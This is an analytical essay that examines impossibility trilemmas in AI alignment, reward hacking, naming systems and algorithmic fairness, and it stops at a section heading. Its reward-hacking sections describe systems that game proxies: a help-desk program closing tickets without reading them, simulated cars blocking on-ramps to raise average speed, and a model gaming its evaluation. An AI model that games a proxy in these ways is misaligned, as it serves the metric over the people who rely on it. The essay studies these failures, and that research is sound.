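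Autonomy here means that the share of inputs on which the agent asks for help approaches zero as $T$ grows. Reliability means that its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. The agent may never see the same input twice, so Plaut and colleagues assume that it can transfer knowledge between similar inputs. If it copies what the mentor did on a similar input, the added risk is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two inputs.

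Even so, they show that in the worst case an agent that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and a query in one section gives no information about the rest. With a million inputs, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, an agent that asks in only a few hundred sections has to guess in the others and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds a risk of only 1 in 40,000 on average, but after about half a million wrong guesses, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000.

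Autonomy and reliability become compatible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. In the bad example, it grows with the number of sections. If it is finite, and no small set of inputs is too likely, an algorithm by Plaut and colleagues satisfies both properties. The algorithm favors policies that have agreed with the mentor so far. Before taking an action, it checks whether the current input is close to an earlier one on which the mentor took that action, and asks for help if not.

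Whether an agent can be creative, autonomous and reliable at once depends on what "creative" means. An agent can handle endlessly new inputs autonomously and reliably if good behavior follows a learnable pattern, but not if every small region of inputs has its own rule.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If $n$ numbers describe each input, the bound on the share of queries shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. With one number per input, halving the bound takes 64 times as many inputs. With 100 numbers it takes $2^{402}$ times as many, more than any agent will ever see. An actual agent may ask less often than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

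The order of quantifiers matters again for "however long it runs". *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a follow-up, stresses that the total risk falls as the planned number of steps $T$ grows, and that the algorithm's settings depend on $T$. The theorem therefore provides a separate agent for each length of run, while the trilemma concerns a single agent for every length. At least when the mentor never errs, this gap is easy to close by running the algorithm in phases, each twice as long as the last. The bounds on the risk added by each phase then shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and a long enough first phase makes that sum arbitrarily small.

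### Aligned on average, aligned in results, or never catastrophic

Write $\hat R$ for the proxy reward and $U$ for the true utility. The difference between them is the *misspecification*. At least three conditions on a policy $\pi$ go by the name "aligned":

- A small *alignment gap*, $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat R]-\mathbb E_\pi[U]$. The proxy is about right, on average, about what the policy does.
- Small *regret*, $\max_{\pi'}\mathbb E_{\pi'}[U]-\mathbb E_\pi[U]$. No other policy would serve people much better.
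- No catastrophe. The utility stays above some minimum for every input and every output the policy might produce.

In this example, assistants answer health questions. A good answer is worth 90 points, a refusal 0, and advice to take a lethal dose −10,000. The third assistant below gives lethal advice once in 10,000 answers, and the raters who supply the proxy reward don't notice it.

| Assistant | Average proxy reward | Average true utility | Alignment gap | Regret | Catastrophe possible |
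|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | No |
| Gives good answers, with flattery that raters overvalue | 120 | 90 | 30 | 0 | No |
| Gives good answers, rarely a lethal one | 90 | 89 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the refuser has an acceptable gap, the flatterer has acceptable regret, and the assistant that sometimes kills people is acceptable on both measures. A trilemma that defined alignment by the gap would therefore count the refuser, a degenerate system, as aligned.

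Published measures differ in the same way. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures misalignment as the absolute difference between the two rewards, averaged over what the policy does, so the refuser gets a perfect score. Ulurmak and Kurban define the gap as the true utility of a hypothetical good policy minus the true utility of the actual policy, which is regret.

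A stronger condition connects the proxy to regret. If $\hat R$ and $U$ differ by at most $c$ for every possible output, then the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximizes the proxy has regret of at most $2c$. To see why, compare it with the truly best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat R]-c\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\hat R]-c\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[U]-2c .$$

The condition has to hold for outputs that no one has seen yet, and the lethal answer violates it by about 10,000 points.

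Averages over time also hide catastrophes. The usual standard in learning theory is that the average regret per step approaches zero. A surgical robot that kills 100 patients in its first 10,000 operations and 1,000 in its first million meets that standard, because its death rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero instead.

### Capable of what

"Capable" can refer to how hard training pushed a system or to what the system achieves. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the two separately. A policy acts at random at zero optimization pressure and is the best possible policy for the proxy at maximum pressure, and the paper records the true reward at each level.

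Suppose a company trains a help desk program to close as many tickets as possible, when what customers want is solved problems.

| Optimization pressure | Tickets closed per hour | Problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Moderate | 15 | 9 |
| Maximum | 60 | 0 |

The last program closes tickets without reading them. It is the most capable of the three if capability means optimization pressure or success at the proxy, but the least capable if it means the number of problems solved.

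A trilemma between capability and alignment has to define "capable" so that the two can conflict. If "capable" means achieving high true utility, a fully capable system has no regret, so it is aligned in that sense by definition. If it means optimization pressure, a nontrivial theorem is possible, for instance that true utility must fall once the pressure passes some level. Safety researchers often mean a third thing, the ability to achieve whatever goal the system has. Testing this ability requires a list of goals and a score for each.

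Researchers already measure the degree of one such conflict, the *alignment tax*, which is the loss of ability that safety training causes. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026) models it with a continuous parameter that runs from a full trade-off to complete independence, and derives tax rates for individual tasks that one could compute before training. The paper also mentions observations that fit the model but doesn't count them as evidence, since any model with such a parameter would fit them. An informal trilemma should meet the same standard, and illustrating it with a few well-chosen systems isn't enough.

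### Generalizing to which cases

A system generalizes if it still works when conditions change, so the word means nothing definite until someone names the changes. Suppose a program always recommends 500 milligrams of a drug, and this is wrong for one in 1,000 of the adults in its training data. Let $P$ be the mix of patients in training and $Q$ the mix at a new hospital. If no kind of patient is more than $k$ times as common at the hospital as in training, the error rate can grow at most $k$-fold:

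$$Q(x)\le k\,P(x)\ \text{for every } x\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\text{error}_Q\le k\cdot\text{error}_P .$$

With $k=20$, the program errs on at most 2% of patients. It generalizes to every hospital in this family. At a children's hospital it may be wrong on every patient, and the inequality does not bound its error rate there because the training data contained no children.

If "generalizes" covered every possible change, a trilemma would be trivially true, because no learner can handle data unrelated to anything it has seen.

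An alignment trilemma also has to define what is supposed to generalize from training. *Selective Generalization* scores a model separately on its training task, on capability on other data, and on alignment on other data. Training on a few math problems could make a model better at mathematics in general and also ruder in general. In the paper's experiments, alignment data made up less than a quarter of the training data and did not cover every context where bad behavior appeared, because a developer would face the same limits.

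Even a widely used formal definition can be incomplete. A system shows *goal misgeneralization* if it competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. Di Langosco and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2022. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they formally defined what counts as pursuing a goal but not what counts as a low true reward.

### Reward hacking as a misranked pair

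Informally, the help desk program is *reward hacking* when it raises its proxy reward at the expense of what people want. Two research groups formally defined the term in different ways and proved very different theorems.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies $\Pi$ if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward of a policy under each, the condition is

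$$\exists\,\pi,\pi'\in\Pi:\quad J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\ \text{ and }\ J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that cleans some of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. Suppose the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen. If the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms, the proxy and the owner's values form an unhackable pair. A list with a higher proxy score includes at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, so even if it drops the kitchen, it is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

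The proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. One policy cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise cleans nothing, so it earns half a point on average under both the proxy and the owner's reward. Another policy always cleans only the kitchen, which earns nothing under the proxy and one point under the owner's reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy above the second, which is the wrong order under the owner's reward, although neither reward has changed.

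Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their Theorem 1 covers any set of policies that includes all small variations of some policy, such as the set of all policies that may randomize. Two reward functions are unhackable on such a set only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank the policies identically. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

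The proof depends on the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. One can therefore treat a policy as a point in space and each reward function as an arrow, after removing the directions in which no policy can move. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be two such arrows that point in different directions, with an angle $\theta$ between them, and change the policy slightly in the direction

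$$v=\frac{R_1}{|R_1|}-\frac{R_2}{|R_2|}.$$

The first reward rises in proportion to $|R_1|(1-\cos\theta)$, and the second falls in proportion to $|R_2|(1-\cos\theta)$. The two rewards therefore rank the old and new policies in opposite orders, unless their arrows point in exactly the same direction.

With a finite set of policies, there may be no small step in the direction $v$. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that for such a set, a non-trivial, unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists if at least two policies behave differently. As printed, the theorem fails for a set of two policies. If the true reward ranks the first policy higher, a non-trivial proxy either does the same, so its ranking isn't different, or ranks the second higher, so it is hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version, which requires that the policies, as points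 in space, do not all lie on one line.

Theorem 1 is already being stated without one of its exceptions. The abstract of the 2022 paper states that two reward functions can only be unhackable if one is constant, which omits the case where both rank policies identically. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeats the short version and concludes that every non-trivial proxy has exploits, but a proxy equal to twice the true reward is a counterexample.

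The definition of hackability requires only that a misranked pair exist, and training may never reach it, so treating hackability as a prediction is another common overstatement. The definition also counts harmless pairs. Skalse and colleagues note that a dishwashing robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning its job, but a policy that did so would make its reward hackable. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest versions that ignore small losses or weigh pairs by how likely training is to encounter them. Their conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" therefore goes beyond the theorem, which does not cover how training moves through the set of policies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) accounts for training in its own definition, under which hacking occurs when optimization shifts probability toward outputs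 with high proxy reward and lower true reward.

### Reward hacking as doing worse than before

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of a proxy on how designers choose one. For example, a traffic engineer rewards self-driving cars for high average speed because, with ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The *base policy* the engineer has in mind is normal human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues count a reward function as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They don't require the two rewards to stay within a constant of each other, because in realistic cases the difference can be arbitrarily large in rare situations.

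Reward hacking then means that a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The cleaning robot example shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose the base policy cleans each room with probability 1/2, which leaves an average of 1.5 rooms clean.

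| Proxy rewards | Hackable (Skalse), fixed lists | Hackable (Skalse), random choices allowed | Hackable (Laidlaw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every room, with doubled points | No | No | No |
| Attic and bedroom | No | Yes | No |
| Attic only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maximizing the proxy for the attic and bedroom produces at least two clean rooms, which beats the base policy, but maximizing the proxy for the attic alone may produce only one.

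Because the correlation holds only where the base policy goes, a guarantee has to limit how far the new policy strays. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this by the $\chi^2$ divergence. For each combination of situation and action, take the ratio of its frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the base policy. The divergence is the average of (ratio − 1)² under the base policy. Let $\Delta\hat R$ and $\Delta U$ be the gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy, each in units of its standard deviation under that policy. Their Theorem 5.1 is

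$$\Delta U\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\Delta\hat R-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

A correlation of $r$ means that the standardized proxy equals $r$ times the standardized true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new policy can make situations with large errors more common, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error at a divergence of $\chi^2$ can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting the largest possible error term, $\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, from the proxy gain and dividing by $r$ gives the theorem.

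Suppose $r=0.8$, and half of what the base policy does scores one standard deviation above the average proxy reward and half scores one below. A new policy that keeps only the higher-scoring half, in the same proportions, gains one standard deviation of proxy reward and has $\chi^2=1$, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$. Now suppose instead that the top 1% of what the base policy does averages three standard deviations above the mean. A policy that keeps only this 1%, in the same proportions, gains three standard deviations of proxy reward, but its $\chi^2$ is 99. The lower bound is then about −3.7, so the theorem no longer rules out hacking. If a policy does anything the base policy never does, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

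Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a sharper bound by considering the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy:

$$\Delta U\;\ge\; r\,\Delta\hat R-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-(\Delta\hat R)^2}.$$

For the policy that keeps the better half, this gives 0.8, which is exactly the true gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested training that penalizes divergence from the base policy. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Training without a penalty led to a true reward of −599, compared with −73 for the base policy (in thousands). The usual penalty in RLHF limits how much the policy's choices change in each situation. It failed here because giving slightly less insulin every time eventually leads to very different blood sugar levels. Penalizing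 changes in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there raised the true reward to −48. For a chatbot that gives single replies, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, and measuring divergence with $\chi^2$ instead of the standard measure raised the score only from 16.8 to 16.9. The "true" reward in that test was a larger learned model, and the experimenters found that training could hack it too.

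The guarantee is conditional on $r$, which nobody can measure without access to the true reward. Liu and colleagues therefore treat $r$ as a setting that the designer chooses, with lower values meaning more caution. Avoiding reward hacking in this sense also doesn't require good performance, since a system that copies the base policy exactly avoids it, however bad that policy is. In a pandemic simulation, the best penalized policy scored −10.2 against the base policy's −12.3, so it had not hacked its reward. Its regret was still large, because a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.7.

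## How a trilemma is refuted, and when it is true by definition

A single system refutes a trilemma if it has all three properties in every environment that the claim covers:

$$\exists s \in S\;\; \forall e \in E:\;\; P_1(s,e) \wedge P_2(s,e) \wedge P_3(s,e)$$

A demonstration under easy conditions does not refute a trilemma, and neither does a system that meets definitions other than the trilemma's own. A counterexample can also refute a published theorem, as one does for Gaikwad's theorem about alignment. A long dispute about names on the internet shows how hard it can be to agree that a counterexample has succeeded.

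### Zooko's triangle

A naming system tells computers which address or cryptographic key belongs to a name such as example.com. Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn (2001), in *Names*, doubted that any such system could have three properties at once:

- People can remember and use the names.
- The system is secure, so no attacker can make a lookup return an incorrect value. A universal policy on who owns which name determines what counts as incorrect.
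- The system is decentralized, so no central authority can control the names.

The argument for this claim, which became known as Zooko's triangle, starts with names that anyone can check. A *hash function* turns any data into a short, random-looking string called a hash, and in practice nobody can find two pieces of data with the same hash. If a document's name is its hash, users can check that they got the right document without trusting anybody, but they can't remember the name. A name like "bakery" is easy to remember, but nothing in it shows which key it belongs to, so somebody has to decide.

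Each pair of properties already had a working example. DNS, the internet's naming system, has memorable names under a central authority. Names made from hashes are secure and decentralized. The file-sharing network Freenet had a decentralized system with memorable names, though it was close to degenerate because anyone could make any name point to anything. Wilcox-O'Hearn offered no proof but wrote "Show me that I'm wrong", adding that a challenger would first have to specify the ownership policy.

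In January 2011 the programmer Aaron Swartz took up the challenge with an idea from the digital currency Bitcoin. In his design, everyone keeps a copy of one list, in which each line contains a name, its owner's key and an arbitrary number. A line is valid only if the hash of the whole list up to that point begins with a set number of zero bits. The only practical way to find a number that works is trial and error, which takes about a million attempts on average for 20 zero bits. The first line that contains a name determines its owner, and newcomers accept the longest list they can find. To steal a name, a thief would have to redo the work for its line and every later one, and build a longer list than everybody else's. Even then, computers already in the network would keep their old list, so only newcomers would be fooled.

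Namecoin, a currency with a built-in naming system, implemented a similar design that April. *An empirical study of Namecoin and lessons for decentralized namespace design* (Kalodner, Carlsten and colleagues, 2015) says that this technology provides all three properties as long as the participants who control most of the computing power follow the rules.

### Whether Namecoin counts as a counterexample

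Two years later, Wachs, Schanzenbach and Grothoff (2013) proved the triangle as a theorem in *On the Feasibility of a Censorship Resistant Decentralized Name System*. They assumed an attacker like a national government, with more computing power than all honest users combined and any number of false identities, but unable to break encryption or take over users' own computers. A name counts as memorable if an attacker could find it by listing possible names. A system counts as secure if honest users can register names and look them up correctly despite the attacker. Wilcox-O'Hearn confirmed that these definitions matched the original intention.

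In the proof, the attacker lists all memorable names and registers every one before anyone else does. Since a name has the same owner for all users, nobody else can own any of them.

Namecoin doesn't contradict this theorem because its security depends on the attacker having less computing power than the honest users. Wachs and colleagues add that the theorem is false under weaker assumptions. So whether the triangle holds depends on the attacker's strength, which the 2001 essay didn't specify. The proof also depends on counting registration as part of security. If names are first come, first served, a lookup that returns the squatter's key is correct under the 2001 definition. An attacker with most of the computing power could still violate that definition by rewriting the list for newcomers.

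Other critics questioned the remaining terms. The blog post *Revisiting Zooko's triangle* points out that systems like Namecoin provide eventual consistency rather than an absolutely secure view, so two users may briefly see different owners for a name. Bonneau (2015), in *Namecoin, squatting and decentralized solutions to Zooko's triangle*, finds "human-meaningful" poorly defined. The Namecoin study, which Bonneau co-authored, found that only 28 of roughly 120,000 registered names had real content and did not belong to squatters. If squatters hold the desirable names, people can read them but perhaps not use them. Some conflicts have no technical answer, such as whether Jaguar Cars or the Jacksonville Jaguars should own "jaguars".

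Squatting is a serious defect, but it shows only that users need a fourth property, a sensible allocation of names, which the triangle doesn't include. Namecoin is still a valid counterexample to the original claim if the attacker has a minority of the computing power and eventual agreement counts as security.

A mailing-list contributor quoted by Manian (2014) argued that a single global list is a central authority, one that results from a majority vote. This reply would protect the triangle from every counterexample, but only by making it true by definition. Any system that gives everyone the same answer has to settle on one assignment of names, and if that alone makes it centralized, no system can be both global and decentralized.

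### When one property rules out another

A trilemma is true by definition when its author defines one property as the lack of another. For example, nobody can be rich, married and a bachelor, because a bachelor is by definition unmarried. The third property, here being rich, makes no difference.

Venugopal's trilemma for language models has this problem. In one of the examples, student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and student B has 8.7 and severe need. A user asks who should receive a scholarship. Grades favor A and need favors B, but the prompt doesn't specify which matters more. An answer is strongly correct if the premises entail it, and decisive if it names a student. It is strictly unbiased if it favors neither student without support from the premises. For an answer $y$, the proof turns the last two definitions into

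$$\text{decisive}\Rightarrow y\in\{A,B\},\qquad \text{unbiased}\Rightarrow y\notin\{A,B\}.$$

Being unbiased and being decisive contradict each other directly, whether or not the model must also be correct. Being correct and being decisive also conflict, even without the requirement to be unbiased, because the premises entail neither "A" nor "B". The model can only be both correct and unbiased, which it achieves by refusing to answer, so the designer is really choosing whether the model should answer.

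Like every theorem, CAP follows from its definitions, but it also depends on a fact about networks, since a server could answer correctly if it somehow learned of the latest write. In the scholarship case, a model that named a student would count as biased even if it knew exactly what the committee wanted, because the criterion isn't in the prompt. Venugopal allows outside knowledge for factual questions. Otherwise, answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France would be biased. It is unclear why knowledge of what scholarships are usually for shouldn't be allowed too.

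The paper also gives a looser definition earlier, under which a model may prefer one answer if it states its assumption. The reply "Assuming that grades come first, choose A" names a student and discloses the assumption. It also follows from the premises if we read it as a conditional, so it seems to have all three properties. The trilemma is therefore trivially true under the definition in the proof but open to refutation under the looser one. Venugopal recommends such replies but says they meet weakened versions of the properties.

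A result that is true by definition can still be useful. Suppose a benchmark includes the scholarship question and deducts points both for refusing and for choosing without support. No model can get full marks, so a developer shouldn't try to remove the fault through training. Venugopal also warns that answering "both options are equally good" doesn't avoid the problem, because the premises don't support that claim either. But the result doesn't show how often users ask such questions, or how much usefulness a model loses by stating its assumptions.

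### Fairness theorems that state their exceptions

Some American courts use risk scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica reported that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing in both groups, because about the same share of those who received it went on to reoffend.

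Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both observations could be accurate and that the second helps to explain the first. Let $p$ be a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who reoffend. The *precision* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The *miss rate* (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool doesn't flag, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it does. Then

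$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

This follows from counting the people in each category. The tool correctly flags a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. Each correct flag comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones on average, and the false flags all go to people who don't reoffend, who make up a share $1-p$ of the group.

Suppose two groups of 3,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and the tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both.

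| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 1,500 | 900 |
| Correct flags | 1,050 | 630 |
| False flags | 700 | 420 |
| Non-reoffenders | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

An innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were equal, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants by the formula. The actual miss rates also differed, which widened the gap.

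Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores between 0 and 1. They ask for *calibration*, meaning that in each group, a share $v$ of the people with score $v$ reoffend. They also require that reoffenders have the same average score $y$ in both groups, and that non-reoffenders have the same average score $x$. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

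$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p.$$

For base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, this gives $x=1-y$ and $x=\tfrac37(1-y)$. Both hold only if $y=1$ and $x=0$, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, so imperfect prediction is also possible. For example, everyone could get the same score, though that system is degenerate. The theorem covers every method of assigning scores, including human judgment, and its statement includes these exceptions.

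Besides the same two exceptions, Chouldechova's result has a third that summaries often omit. If the precision is 1, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0 whatever the base rate. A tool that never flags anyone wrongly and misses 30% of reoffenders in each group therefore has equal precision, miss rates and false positive rates across the groups, even though its predictions are imperfect. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies to this tool, because people rated low-risk reoffend at different rates in the two groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, about 23% of them reoffend in the first group and 11% in the second.

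Designers can also avoid the impossibility by applying the fairness conditions to different outputs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibration of the scores but equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions based on them. The impossibility doesn't apply because it concerns conditions on a single output. However, people who see only the decisions can't rely on them equally for both groups. With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both groups, a high-risk decision is right 78% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

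### How much approximate fairness is possible

Both theorems require exact equality, so they would be of little practical use if a small tolerance removed the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) likewise shows that the impossibility weakens smoothly as the constraints loosen, but notes that its bound isn't meant to be tight.

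"Nearly" can cover a lot. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that with a small margin of error, many models have approximately equal precision, miss rates and false positive rates despite moderate differences in base rates. They supported this with experiments on five real datasets. Chouldechova's formula shows how it can happen. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 30% in both groups, the false positive rates differ by almost 16 points. A designer who tolerates gaps of five points can spread the difference over all three measures:

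| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 62.5% | 57.5% | 5.0 |
| Miss rate | 32.5% | 27.5% | 5.0 |
| False positive rate | 40.5% | 35.7% | 4.8 |

The formula only shows that these rates are consistent with one another. Whether a model can reach them depends on the data.

It also matters whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio, and ProPublica's complaint was about a ratio. If two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and both have a precision of 90% and a miss rate of 30%, their false positive rates are 7.8% and 3.3%. The difference is under five points, but an innocent member of the first group is 2.3 times as likely to get a high-risk rating. As long as precision and miss rates are equal across the groups and some high-risk ratings are wrong, that ratio depends only on the base rates, so better prediction doesn't reduce it.

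Bell and colleagues also found that fair models can be easier to find when a program may select only a few people. Part of the reason may be trivial, since a tool that flags very few people in each group will have similar error rates across groups. For example, if a tool flags 2% of each of two groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, neither group's false positive rate can exceed 4% and neither group's miss rate can fall below 93%.

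Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. They represent the difference between two groups' data as an arrow and each criterion as a direction in which to measure it. A finite list leaves some directions unchecked. If the groups differ at all but pass every test on the list, the arrow must point in an unchecked direction, and a test in that direction would fail. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

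The result depends on treating every measurable difference as a violation. Two groups of loan applicants might have the same average income and debt while incomes vary more in one group, and many people wouldn't call that difference unfair. To that extent the theorem is true by definition. Smola and Smola also derive a frontier between fairness and predictive information, which is more useful to a designer. The more the base rates differ, the more fairness a designer has to give up to keep the same amount of information.

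### Evidence against an empirical trade-off

One counterexample refutes a universal claim but not a claim about a tendency, so anyone who claims a tendency has to say in advance what evidence would count against it.

Ulurmak and Kurban do this for three kinds of claim:

- Suppose someone claims that a benchmark score has improved without a real gain in ability. It counts against the claim if the improvement also appears on hidden questions, under other test procedures, on outside tasks and in other groups of models, with uncertainty small compared with the gain.
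- Suppose someone claims that optimizing a learned reward harms what people want. It counts against the claim if stronger optimization improves both the reward and a separate measure of the target, across training runs and changes of conditions chosen beforehand.
- Suppose someone claims that a model games its evaluation. It counts against the claim if the suspicious behavior disappears once researchers control for misunderstood prompts, ordinary changes in the data and grading errors.

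Measuring the target separately from the proxy matters most, because if the same judge grades both, its mistakes can make them appear to agree. A noisy measure of the target can also make a good proxy look bad, so researchers need to repeat the measurement.

Ulurmak and Kurban also limit what each kind of evidence can support. Finding that models respond differently to small changes in wording shows a symptom, and connecting that symptom to the repeated selection of high-scoring models shows an association. To support a causal claim, researchers have to either change the optimization, the proxy or the conditions and then measure both proxy and target, or explain the mechanism in a way that survives competing tests.

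Their own ten-model audit doesn't reach that level. They expected capability and safety to vary differently across models, and a strong positive association between capability and resistance to repeated attacks would have counted against that expectation. But capability scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.92, and 13 of the 70 basic values were estimates, so the result was too uncertain to count for or against it.

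A proper test would train copies of one model under different amounts of optimization pressure, keeping everything else as constant as possible. It would also have to cover the range in which the proponents expect harm. The help desk program, for example, did better under moderate pressure than under none, so a study that stopped there would have missed the collapse at maximum pressure. Unless proponents say at what pressure they expect the decline to begin, they can dismiss any study that finds no decline by saying the pressure was too low.

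## Optimization, value capture and generalization: one trilemma in three versions

A theorist can try to derive the point where optimization pressure begins to do harm from a model of training, instead of measuring it. Gaikwad (2025) attempted this in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* and concluded that optimizing an imperfect proxy always widens the gap between the proxy and what people want. This is a single-author working paper, and Gaikwad invites readers to revise and criticize it. Gaikwad posted three versions within eleven days, and the main claim changed each time.

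| Version | The three properties | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| September 4, 2025 | Optimization strength, value capture, generalization | Strong pressure on an imperfect proxy drives the alignment gap to infinity |
| September 10, 2025 | Helpfulness, harmlessness, faithfulness | A learner with limited feedback must lose a fixed amount |
| September 15, 2025 | Any three objectives that disagree | The unavoidable loss shrinks as feedback accumulates |

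### The model of training

Take one prompt and a finite list of possible responses. The starting policy gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$. Its proxy reward $\hat R(y)$ and true utility $U(y)$ both lie between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat R]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. It is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$. Because the formula divides the penalty by $\beta$, a large $\beta$ means strong pressure here, the reverse of the usual convention in RLHF. The best policy is

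$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta\hat R(y)}}{Z_\beta},$$

where $Z_\beta$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a short proof of this standard fact. Multiplying the objective by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi[\hat R]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log Z_\beta-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

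The term $\log Z_\beta$ is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the right side is largest when $\pi=\pi_\beta$. When $\beta=0$, the policy remains the same as the starting model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ grows without limit, training becomes maximization of the proxy over the responses the starting model could have given.

The alignment gap at pressure $\beta$ is $\Delta(\beta)=\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[\hat R]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[U]$. To see how it changes, raise $\beta$ slightly. The probability of each response then changes at the rate

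$$\pi_\beta(y)\,\big(\hat R(y)-\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[\hat R]\big),$$

so responses with above-average proxy reward gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by any quantity $f(y)$ and adding up over the responses gives the *covariance identity*:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[f]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(f,\hat R).$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. With $f=\hat R-U$, the identity becomes

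$$\Delta'(\beta)=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(\hat R-U,\;\hat R).$$

The gap therefore grows when the proxy tends to overrate the responses it scores highly, and shrinks when it tends to underrate them. The mathematics is correct up to this point.

### The Strong Trilemma and a counterexample

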